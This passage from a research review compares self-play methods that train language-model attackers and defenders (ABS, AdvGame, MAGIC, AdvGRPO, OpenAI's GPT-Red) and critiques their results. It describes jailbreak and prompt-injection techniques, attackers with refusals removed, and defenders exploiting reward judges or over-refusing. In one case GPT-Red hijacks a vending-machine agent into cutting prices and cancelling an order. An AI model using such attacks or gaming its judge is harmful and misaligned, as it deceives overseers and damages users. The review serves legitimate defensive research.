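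A loss this small seems unlikely to halve an attacker's success rate. But losses might build up over hundreds of steps, and the main measurement used a model that had not yet trained in either role, so it can't show whether the conflict grows during shared training. When the team repeated the measurement with attacker and defender adapters that had already trained separately, the conflict on harmful prompts was about half as large, at −0.005. Smaller models might suffer more because they have less capacity to keep the roles separate. Measuring the conflict throughout a Self-RedTeam run on a 3B or 7B model would answer both questions.

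*Be Your Own Red Teamer* argues that the same pull in two directions is a strength because it forces one model to become both an inventive attacker and a robust defender. The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1, so their equally weighted sum can't increase here either, and training again has to credit each role separately to work.

### One frozen model with two adapters

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, or ABS, which puts an attacker adapter and a defender adapter on one frozen base. Each adapter is a low-rank correction to the model's weight matrices. For a frozen matrix W, the model uses

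W + (α / k) · B · A

in which B has only k columns and A has only k rows. The number k is the adapter's rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but a rank-16 correction to it has only 128,000 trainable numbers. ABS applies these corrections throughout the attention and feed-forward layers, which make up most of the network.

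Each role's reward updates only that role's adapter, so the side effect ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ disappears. The roles still influence each other through the prompts and replies they exchange. Using two full networks, as Wen et al. and Paulus et al. do, would also remove the side effect but take much more memory.

ABS doesn't save much time, though. For a 7B model, 100 training steps took about two and a half hours on three H200 processors, slightly longer than a full Self-RedTeam run on four.

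### Stronger attackers at 3B and 7B

La Malfa and colleagues adapted Self-RedTeam's code and kept its training prompts, instructions and judge. To compare the attackers, they gave each one 100 harmful requests to disguise, and GPT-5.4 decided whether the defender's reply gave substantial harmful help. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attacker | Defender | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Original model | 35% | 24% |
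| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |

With 100 prompts, the gaps against the original model have margins of error of roughly 12 points at 3B and 10 points at 7B, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gaps. They might still come from chance differences between training runs, because the comparison uses only one trained attacker of each kind at each size.

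The cross-play results in the bottom two rows differ in both attacker and defender. La Malfa and colleagues read them as showing that the Self-RedTeam defender is "markedly more permissive", but stronger ABS attackers would produce the same pattern. Compared with the original models, the ABS defenders cut the success of Self-RedTeam's attackers by two-thirds at 3B and one-third at 7B. The Self-RedTeam defenders cut the success of the stronger ABS attackers by about half at 3B and about a quarter at 7B. Most of the difference in cross-play therefore seems to come from the attackers. Testing each attacker against both defenders would settle the question.

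Part of the 3B gap comes from the attacker's failure to follow instructions. Self-RedTeam's 3B attacker often wrote comments about improving the prompt instead of the prompt itself, so the defender had no harmful request to answer. It also used the private reasoning format in only 9% of its attacks, although training rewards that format. Interference between the attacker and defender roles could have caused these failures, but so could full fine-tuning of a small model or a test that did not match its training.

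At 7B, Self-RedTeam's attacker did write coherent prompts, so that result is better evidence. The ABS attacks were much longer, averaging 251 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 90 for Self-RedTeam, and wrapped the request in more context. Longer attacks are legitimate, and a developer would want to know about them, but the length might come from the adapters or the training settings rather than from separating the roles. A comparison at 14B would have been cleaner because the two methods wrote attacks of similar length, 136 and 122 tokens, but La Malfa and colleagues report no attack success rates at that size.

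### Safer defenders only at the smallest size

La Malfa and colleagues also tested the defenders on seven sets of harmful requests. At 3B, ABS did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven. At 7B, each method did better on three, and they tied on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better on five; disguised HarmBench attacks, for example, succeeded 5.6% of the time against it and 9.3% against ABS. If separate weights make a stronger attacker, and a stronger attacker makes a safer defender, ABS should have kept its lead as the models grew, unless larger networks suffer less from the conflict.

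Full fine-tuning could also explain the results at 3B. Self-RedTeam changes every weight, while ABS changes 1% to 3% as many parameters. The 3B model's average score on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% after Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% after ABS. La Malfa and colleagues say the score dropped because fine-tuning makes small models forget what they knew, which could happen even if the model were trained in only one role.

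ABS also used learning rates at least twice as high as Self-RedTeam's, and a KL setting of 0.3 rather than 0.01. The experiment has no control in which a single adapter plays both roles under ABS's training settings, so it can't separate the effect of splitting the roles from the effect of using adapters.

ABS was also unstable. One 7B adapter of rank 32 worked normally after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100, when it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. Collapsed models typically produced strings of exclamation marks. The main results use rank 32 at 3B and 14B but rank 16 at 7B, and the 14B run lasted 125 steps while the others lasted 100. If La Malfa and colleagues chose these settings using the same benchmarks, the comparison favours ABS. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, moved Self-RedTeam from Llama to Qwen models without changing its main settings.

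The claim that ABS avoids over-refusal better is also doubtful. The text and one table give the 7B ABS model a score of 91.5% for answering XSTest's safe prompts, slightly above the original model. The main results table gives 88.4%, slightly below Self-RedTeam's 88.8%. The higher figure is also the model's score for refusing XSTest's harmful prompts, so it may have come from the wrong column.

### Two sets of figures for the same method

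Self-RedTeam looks far weaker in La Malfa and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts.

| Size | Original (Self-RedTeam paper) | Self-RedTeam (same paper) | Original (ABS paper) | Self-RedTeam (ABS paper) | ABS (ABS paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 86.6% | 53.9% | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7B | 86.4% | 48.9% | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
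| 14B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam cut attack success at 3B by about 33 percentage points, but La Malfa and colleagues measured a cut of about 6 in the ABS paper. Both teams used the same safety toolkit, so the difference probably lies in how they ran the models. Liu and colleagues let the defender reason privately before answering, with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and judged only the answer. La Malfa and colleagues used the toolkit's standard prompts and settings. If those omit the reasoning instructions, Self-RedTeam would have been tested without the private reasoning it had learned to use in training. However, ABS learned the same format, so it would have had the same disadvantage.

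This can't be the whole explanation, because the original models' scores differ too. The largest discrepancy is on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. Liu and colleagues report that the original 7B model responded safely to 92.0% of them and the Self-RedTeam version to 97.9%. La Malfa and colleagues report 47.0% and 37.1%, with 64.4% for ABS. ABS's biggest lead at 7B is also on StrongREJECT, so that lead depends on a version of the test in which even the original model scored about half what Liu and colleagues report.

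In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues tested every pairing of trained and untrained attackers and defenders, which their earlier cross-play had not done. They used separate adapters on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Attacks succeeded on 18.6% of 1,040 harmful goals when neither side was trained, 23.5% when only the attacker was, 8.2% when only the defender was, and 10.9% when both were. Training therefore improved each role against both trained and untrained opponents, although nearly half of the goals had also appeared in training. This is good evidence that both roles can be trained with separate adapters, but the experiment had no shared-weight model for comparison.

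## Training attacker and defender as separate models

AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the attacker and the defender a full network each. In a summary for the conference, the researchers point out that this yields both a safer defender and an attacker that can test other models for weaknesses.

### Is a model that can attack unsafe?

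Like La Malfa and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues worry that opposing updates will interfere with each other. They also object to shared weights regardless of how training goes, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks, given the right instructions, "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender.

This is partly right, because a public model that writes good attacks on request is a risk, especially if anyone can download it and supply the attacker's instructions. But a model can write attacks and still refuse to answer them. In Paulus and colleagues' own tests, the Self-RedTeam model, which was trained in both roles, gave harmful answers to disguised HarmBench prompts about half as often as the original model.

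Separate training doesn't ensure that the defender can't write attacks, either. AdvGame's defender starts from Qwen2.5-7B, which already writes them when asked. Wen and colleagues had a copy of this model with no further training rewrite 600 harmful requests, and another copy gave harmful replies to 37.3% of the rewritten versions. AdvGame's rewards don't target this ability. One could test for it by giving the attacker's instructions to both finished defenders, AdvGame's and Self-RedTeam's, and comparing what they write, but Paulus and colleagues don't report such a test.

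### Swapped goals

Paulus and colleagues drop the zero-sum rule so that the attacker can't win by making the defender produce gibberish. Instead, they give the attacker the defender's goals with the two kinds of request swapped.

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Get the defender to comply |
| Benign | Comply | Get the defender to deflect |

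Deflecting means steering the user towards safe, related information. The judge is instructed to score a good deflection 8 to 10 out of 10 and a flat refusal only 3 to 5. Gibberish helps neither player because it is both a bad deflection and a bad answer.

The gibberish argument is weaker against Self-RedTeam's actual rewards. If its judge labelled gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender would get the full reward for it on a benign prompt. On a harmful prompt the defender would score 0, halfway between the scores for a refusal and a harmful answer. The attacker would therefore gain something from gibberish, but less than from a real failure. Paulus and colleagues report no AdvGame run with zero-sum rewards, so it isn't clear how much replacing them helped.

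### Comparing pairs and averaging weights

In each round, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways and the defender replies twice to each version. A judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, first checks whether each attack keeps the meaning of the original request. If only one does, it wins automatically. The judge then compares the defender's two replies to each attack and picks the better one. To choose between the attacks, it compares these better replies, so the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender than the current one.

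Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two replies than at giving one reply a reliable score. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns each choice into a training update, which reduces

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here y_w is the winning reply, y_l is the losing reply, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The other symbols mean the same as in the KL penalty. The quantity falls when training raises the winning reply's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the losing reply's. The attacker learns from its pairs of attacks in the same way.

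The networks in training don't write these attacks and replies themselves. A running average of each network's weights, called an exponential moving average (EMA), does the writing:

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights

The average changes more smoothly than the network does, so neither player reacts too strongly to its opponent's latest change. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95, which in this formula would make the average almost identical to the current weights. But they also call γ a decay rate, which usually means the share kept from the old average. That reading fits better with how much the averaging turned out to matter. At the end, they keep the averaged networks rather than the latest ones.

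### How AdvGame compares with Self-RedTeam

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. All rows but one show attack success rates. The first four use fixed sets of disguised prompts, and GPT-4o judges whether the reply was harmful. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. PAIR, TAP and GCG are adaptive attacks, which adjust their prompts to each defender.

| | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
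|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame did much better on everything except GCG, but it refused a few more benign prompts. It kept the original model's general knowledge, and it scored higher on one of two chat tests and slightly lower on the other.

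GCG is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the defender's weights, and its prompts often contain unreadable text. Self-RedTeam's small advantage against GCG is about six of HarmBench's 320 test requests. Paulus and colleagues chose to focus on attacks in natural language, and argue that filters for improbable text can catch the others.

Some of AdvGame's lead, however, may come from longer training and better tuning. Its runs could use 16 H200 processors for up to 48 hours, or 768 processor-hours, while Self-RedTeam's 7B run took about nine processor-hours. Paulus and colleagues also tuned AdvGame's settings extensively but tested the Self-RedTeam model as its developers had released it.

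The results for Llama-3.1-8B are less impressive. AdvGame's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 6.4%, against 11.5% for a Self-RedTeam model that Paulus and colleagues trained themselves. On DAN, AdvGame's rate was 42.0%, worse than Self-RedTeam's 32.3%. The AdvGame model also answered only 69.9% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8% for the original model. Paulus and colleagues blame a weak attacker, which produced too few benign requests that looked suspicious. Their Self-RedTeam model answered only 72.8%, but Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their own version, so Paulus and colleagues may have reproduced the method poorly.

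Over-refusal was even worse in LifelongSA, an earlier method that also trains separate attackers and defenders but updates them in turns. When Paulus and colleagues tested its released Llama model, 0.1% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts succeeded, but the model answered only 11.2% of the benign ones.

### What separation itself contributes

Paulus and colleagues also trained versions of AdvGame with one part changed. One of these, AdvGame-GRPO, is the closest to a version of Self-RedTeam with separate weights for attacker and defender. Its judge scores each reply individually, and it uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

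| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker trained only to follow the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam (shared weights) | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

AdvGame-GRPO beat Self-RedTeam by 2 percentage points on HarmBench, while full AdvGame beat it by 12. On WildJailbreak the leads were 19 and 33 points. So most of AdvGame's advantage on HarmBench, and a large part of it on WildJailbreak, came from changes other than separating the weights. AdvGame-GRPO's lead can't all be credited to separation either, because it also had the swapped goals, a different judge and far more computing power. On HarmBench's undisguised requests, AdvGame-GRPO did worse than Self-RedTeam,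 at 8.4% against 3.8%.

Averaging the weights mattered most. Without it, two separate networks did worse than Self-RedTeam's single network on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak. But averaging made AdvGame-GRPO much worse, raising its attack success from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. GRPO learns best from text that the current network wrote, while DPO also works well with text from a slightly different one. The effect of each part therefore depends on the rest of the method, so the table doesn't show clearly where the improvement came from.

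Judging replies one at a time also led to worse results on the outside tests, even though this version earned higher rewards during training than the full method. Paulus and colleagues conclude that a judge is easier to exploit when it scores each reply alone. A smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, also gave higher rewards, and they suspect that it was exploited too.

The attacker that learned only the format never improved at jailbreaking, but the defender trained against it became almost as safe on HarmBench as the full version. On WildJailbreak, training against this attacker reduced attack success from 69.6% to 16.6%, and using a trained attacker reduced it by a further 8 points. If an attacker that never improves provides most of the benefit, sharing weights might barely reduce the defender's safety, even when it weakens the attacker. However, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders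 improved fastest and ended up most robust when they faced trained attackers rather than frozen ones.

None of these versions puts both roles in one network while keeping the rest of AdvGame the same. An experiment that did so would directly measure the effect of separating them.

### A guarantee for every reply

MAGIC, the method of Wen and colleagues, also uses two networks but updates them in turn. The defender learns for 15 steps while the attacker stays frozen, and then they swap. Both learn by GRPO, with the safety classifier Qwen3Guard as judge. The game is zero-sum, except for a small reward to the attacker for following the required format.

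In this game the attacker moves first and the defender sees the prompt before replying. Wen and colleagues therefore use a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender to have a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. They assume that the defender can always give some safe reply with a reward of at least 0, such as a refusal, and that unsafe replies score below 0. The proof then takes any one prompt:

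1. Let M be the highest reward that any reply to this prompt can earn. The safe reply earns at least 0, so M is at least 0.
2. The defender could always give a reply that earns M. Its best strategy must therefore average M.
3. If it sometimes gave a reply that earned less than M, its average would fall below M. Every reply it might give therefore earns M, and so every one is safe.

This fills the gap in Liu and colleagues' theorem, which bounded only the average reward. MAGIC's actual rewards also satisfy the assumptions. MAGIC deducts 1 point for harm and 0.5 for a wrong refusal, so a harmful answer to a benign request scores −0.5, while a safe refusal of that request scores +0.5.

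The proof does not involve the attacker. Under the theorem, a defender that responds perfectly to every prompt is safe, regardless of whether it learned from an attacker or shares weights with one. In practice, MAGIC trains its defender only on prompts from its attacker, so the defender's safety on other prompts depends on how well that training generalizes.

Nor would it hold with a KL penalty like AdvGame's. The best strategy under that penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

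π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

The exponential is never zero, so any harmful reply the reference model might give stays possible, though it can become very unlikely. MAGIC sets the KL penalty to zero.

### MAGIC's results depend on the judge

Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with two judges. The table again shows attack success rates. AutoDAN-Turbo is an adaptive attack that builds a collection of strategies that have worked.

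| Test | Judge | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| HarmBench, disguised | Qwen3Guard | 36.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% |
| HarmBench, undisguised | Qwen3Guard | 25.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench, undisguised | GPT-4o | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| PAIR | GPT-4o | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| GCG | GPT-4o | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
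| AutoDAN-Turbo | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC beat Self-RedTeam in every row, but the size of its improvement depends on the judge. On undisguised HarmBench requests, the two judges gave the original model almost the same harm rate. After MAGIC's training, Qwen3Guard classified 1.9% of replies as harmful and GPT-4o 13.4%, even though GPT-4o's figure included only replies with the highest harm score. Qwen3Guard also set the rewards during MAGIC's training, so the defender may have learned to exploit it. But the gap between the judges was just as wide for Self-RedTeam, which had trained with WildGuard. Perhaps training against either classifier leads a model towards borderline answers that both classifiers accept.

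In the multi-turn X-Teaming test, at least one of ten attack strategies worked against the original model for 94.9% of harmful requests, against Self-RedTeam for 89.9% and against MAGIC for 85.4%.

The ablations show what the attacker adds. The next table gives results on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, with Qwen3Guard as judge.

| Training | Attack success | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
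| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 2.4% | 49.6% |
| Attacker taught first, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Attacker not taught first, but learning | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Full MAGIC has the highest attack success rate of the four trained versions, but it refuses fewer harmless requests. A defender trained only on plain requests refused half of the benign prompts that looked like attacks. Wen and colleagues think that a skilled, learning attacker writes better such prompts, which stops the defender from winning by refusing everything suspicious.

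AdvGame's ablations seem to show something different, since training the attacker lowered the attack success rate. But Paulus and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the version with the format-only attacker, so the two results may not conflict. MAGIC reports two different attack success rates for its Llama-3.1-8B defender on WildJailbreak, 14.7% in the main results and 28.1% in the ablations.

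Training made the attacker stronger against models it had not trained with. Its success rate rose from 25.0% to 35.8% against Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.7% to 31.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against its training partner, it succeeded 9.0% of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%.

### Making GRPO work for both players

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable, with sharply fluctuating rewards. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft team got it to work with AdvGRPO, which alternates between updating an attacker and a defender, ten steps at a time.

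If the attacker were weak, the defender would deflect almost every attack, and GRPO would have little to learn from. AdvGRPO therefore trains only the attacker at first, against GPT-4.1, and adds the defender once the attacker is competent.

AdvGRPO also handles several rewards at once. The attacker, for instance, earns one reward for drawing out a harmful reply and another for writing a coherent prompt that keeps to the original goal. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.1 on the first reward, and 0.45 and 0.55 on the second. If training just added the scores, the second reward would hardly matter. AdvGRPO first normalises each reward separately within the group, much as Self-RedTeam does for each role. The scores become +1 and −1 on the first reward, and −1 and +1 on the second. The developer then decides how much weight each reward gets.

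The defender in these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with either 7 or 14 billion parameters.

| | Original model | After training with 7B attacker | After training with 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN attack success | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

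The larger attacker produced a safer defender that also refused more harmless prompts. Each column comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. The original model's scores differ from those in the AdvGame paper, where attacks on it succeeded 69.6% of the time on WildJailbreak and 31.6% on HarmBench. The two papers' figures therefore can't show which method is better, although *Learning to Attack and Defend* puts them in the same table.

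The team also removed parts of the method and trained each version three times. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with the full method, 30.4% without separate normalisation and 32.1% without the attacker's head start. The last two results had standard deviations of 15 and 17 points between runs, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. Every version trained stably and remained helpful. The head start and the normalisation therefore seem to make good results more consistent, but something else must explain why GRPO was stable here and not in AdvGame.

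Although training stayed stable, the attacks became repetitive. The attacker eventually presented nearly every request as part of a work of fiction. Two techniques for keeping its word choices varied mostly changed the phrasing but not the strategy. This repetition may be why the defender improved less on DAN, whose jailbreaks are more varied.

### When the attacker refuses to attack

All three projects had to deal with models that refused to play the attacker. To write an attack, a model has to express a harmful request in some form, and safety training teaches it to refuse such tasks. The instructions usually explain that the attack is meant to test another model, but the model may still refuse.

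To keep the attacker from refusing its task, Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusals removed. Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on examples of rewritten requests, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro for the harmful ones. AdvGRPO relied on the rewards the attacker received while training alone. Refusal was the biggest problem for Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers. Its reasoning often identified the task as adversarial and ended in a refusal, and its attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded for 0% of requests from the AdvBench test set. An extra reward for reasoning that stayed on the task helped raise this to 79.1%.

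Removing refusals doesn't make a model good at attacking. A Llama-3.1-8B model without refusals succeeded against GPT-4.1 on only 14.1% of the AdvBench requests, slightly less than an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B at 15.8%. After AdvGRPO's attacker training, the Qwen model reached 72.5%. AdvGame's Llama attacker was the same kind of model as the Llama tested here and probably also started out weak, which fits Paulus and colleagues' explanation of why the defender trained with it over-refused.

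With separate weights, a developer can remove the attacker's refusals or teach it to attack without changing the model that the public will use. With shared weights, the same preparation would also change the defender, and later training would have to undo any damage. However, a separate attacker prepared this way is no longer a copy of the defender when training begins, so it may not have the same weaknesses.

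## One attacker against many defenders of its own lineage

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest test so far of the view that a strong attacker needs many different opponents. It started from GPT-5.5 and trained against GPT-5.5 itself and several older OpenAI models. Wallace and colleagues call this self-play, although the attacker and the defenders are separate models.

The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of GPT-Red's forerunners, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to test the Atlas browser agent. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that the public can't use GPT-Red's attacking skills. Paulus and colleagues objected to shared weights for much the same reason.

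### A round of training

Most of the training concerns prompt injection. The defender works as an agent, which means that it carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as web search, email or a code editor. Wallace and colleagues took these tasks from OpenAI's ordinary training and turned them into contests by letting the attacker alter something that the defender reads. A round runs as follows:

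1. The training system picks a task and one of the defenders to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, usually the output of one tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak (simulated) private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and finally submits one version. The trial runs don't count towards training.
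4. Programs and judge models check that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system scores both sides, and reinforcement learning updates both.

In step 3, the attacker is usually given the user's latest message and the original text it replaces. After a trial, it may also receive a record of everything the defender did, comments from judge models, and often the probability the defender assigned to each word it wrote. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to working. The attacker can also write code to test many variants at once. An outsider attacking a commercial model would usually have less information, so GPT-Red is a demanding training opponent but an imperfect stand-in for a real attacker.

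The checks in step 4 keep the attacker from winning by means no real intruder would have. Someone who controls a web page, for example, can change its text but not how the defender's search tool works. Some checks also limit an attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output. For jailbreaks, the system rejects conversations that no plausible user would have. It also rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate or reword it, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

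The rewards for indirect injections are not zero-sum. The attacker is rewarded if the defender carries out the planted instruction, and the defender is rewarded if it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. If an attack only confuses the defender, neither side gets a reward. The attacker therefore has no incentive to make the defender produce gibberish, a problem that worried Paulus and colleagues, and the defender gains nothing by abandoning every task that looks suspicious.

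In jailbreak tasks, by contrast, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it. A defender trained only on these tasks could defend perfectly by refusing everything, so it needs other training to stay useful.

The method used for GPT-Red trains both sides together, but Wallace and colleagues describe the opponents in the final run as a set of past models and don't say how many of them were still training.

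### Progress without obvious cycling

Wallace and colleagues studied the training process in smaller experiments with direct injections. The attacker started as an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacked the usual training to refuse, and the defender started as a smaller GPT-5-series model.

The attacker's success rate rose each time the attacker found a strategy that worked and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker then moved on to another strategy. Crude attempts to override instructions appeared early, while more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, emerged only later.

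A curve like this could also come from an attacker that rotates through a few old strategies and returns to each one after the defender has forgotten it. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues tested attacker checkpoints against both earlier and later checkpoints of the defender. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all of the defender checkpoints, whereas an attacker that only rotated should have become worse against some of the older ones.

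The test covers only one kind of direct-injection task, and cycles might still appear in longer agent tasks. An attacker that gets better at searching for weaknesses could also beat old defenders even if it has forgotten particular attacks. That would still be progress, but it would depend on whether the attacker can query its target.

The defender also improved, and its robustness to direct injections kept out of training rose almost steadily. A trained attacker kept its advantage over a frozen one even when the frozen attacker could query the defender. Training the attacker took more resources, but the defender would eventually learn little from a frozen one.

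### One opponent or many

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more defenders reduced this problem, especially if each defender was highly robust to a different type of attack.

An invented example shows why the mix of defenders matters. Suppose there are three defenders and three styles of attack, and each style works 80% of the time against a different defender and 10% of the time against the other two. An attacker that always uses the same style succeeds 33% of the time on average. One that first probes the defender to learn which style will work succeeds 80% of the time, so training rewards probing. With only one defender, an attacker can reach 80% by repeating the style that works, and probing adds nothing.

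But if a fourth style worked 85% of the time against all three defenders, the attacker would do best by repeating that one. A population of defenders therefore encourages varied attacks only if its members have different weaknesses. The attacker also needs a way to identify which defender it faces, which GPT-Red can do through its trial queries. DeepMind had used a varied population of opponents for similar reasons in AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program.

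In one demonstration, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. Wallace and colleagues then took the attacks it had found against each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, and the team takes this as a sign that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

That is probably right, but an attack might fail on a second model for two other reasons. The second model may be more robust, in which case attacks that beat strong defenders should also beat weak ones, but not the reverse. Or the attack may have succeeded on the first model partly by luck, because a model samples its output and can respond differently to the same text. The fair baseline for transfer is how often the attack works when replayed against its original target.

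Even perfect tailoring would not guarantee much variety. An attacker could learn just one attack for each of nine defenders, since the rewards that Wallace and colleagues describe include no bonus for finding different attacks on the same defender. They did find varied attacks even within a single task, but they judged this by reading examples and reported no measurement. Tava blamed a similar loss of variety mainly on rewarding only success, which adding more defenders doesn't change.

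The effect on defenders is also uncertain. To measure it, OpenAI could train one attacker against a single defender and another against many, then train a separate copy of a new model on each attacker's attacks. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison. Their evidence supports the claim that training against many opponents makes an attacker more versatile. It is plausible but untested that training on such an attacker's attacks would make a defender safer.

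### How good an attacker it became

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public contest that provides the main outside point of comparison. The security company Gray Swan led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. According to Gray Swan, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and every model failed at least once.

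OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally, with scenarios and goals unlike those in GPT-Red's training, and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

Part of that gap comes from the method of attack. An untrained GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without querying the defender did about as well as the humans. With query access, GPT-5.5 did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also made more use of the queries and succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

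A second comparison shows more clearly what the training contributed. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without that training used the same tools to attack a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft tasks. Each attacker made three independent runs and could carry lessons from one task to the next. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

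GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues do not name the model behind the agent, so it is unclear from this attack whether GPT-Red works on models from other companies.

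Some of its discoveries were relevant beyond OpenAI's own tests. At about the same time, another research team independently found the attack that imitates a defender's reasoning. Developers need an attacker that finds the same weaknesses as outsiders and finds them before release.

### What GPT-5.6 learned from it

OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, through co-training. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI finished GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, the model that the public uses. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker that no longer adapted to its defenses.

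Across releases, this amounts to a slow version of the attack-and-patch loop. OpenAI trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners, and those models then became opponents for the next attacker. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The table shows the main results for GPT-5.6, grouped by where the attacks came from.

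| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and task areas kept out of training | Automated attackers, including GPT-Red | Resisted over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Replay of the injection contest | GPT-Red, adapting to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Imitations of the defender's reasoning | A trained attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |
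| Recorded attacks from the injection contest | Human contestants | Resisted all of them |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises | About the same as GPT-5.5 |

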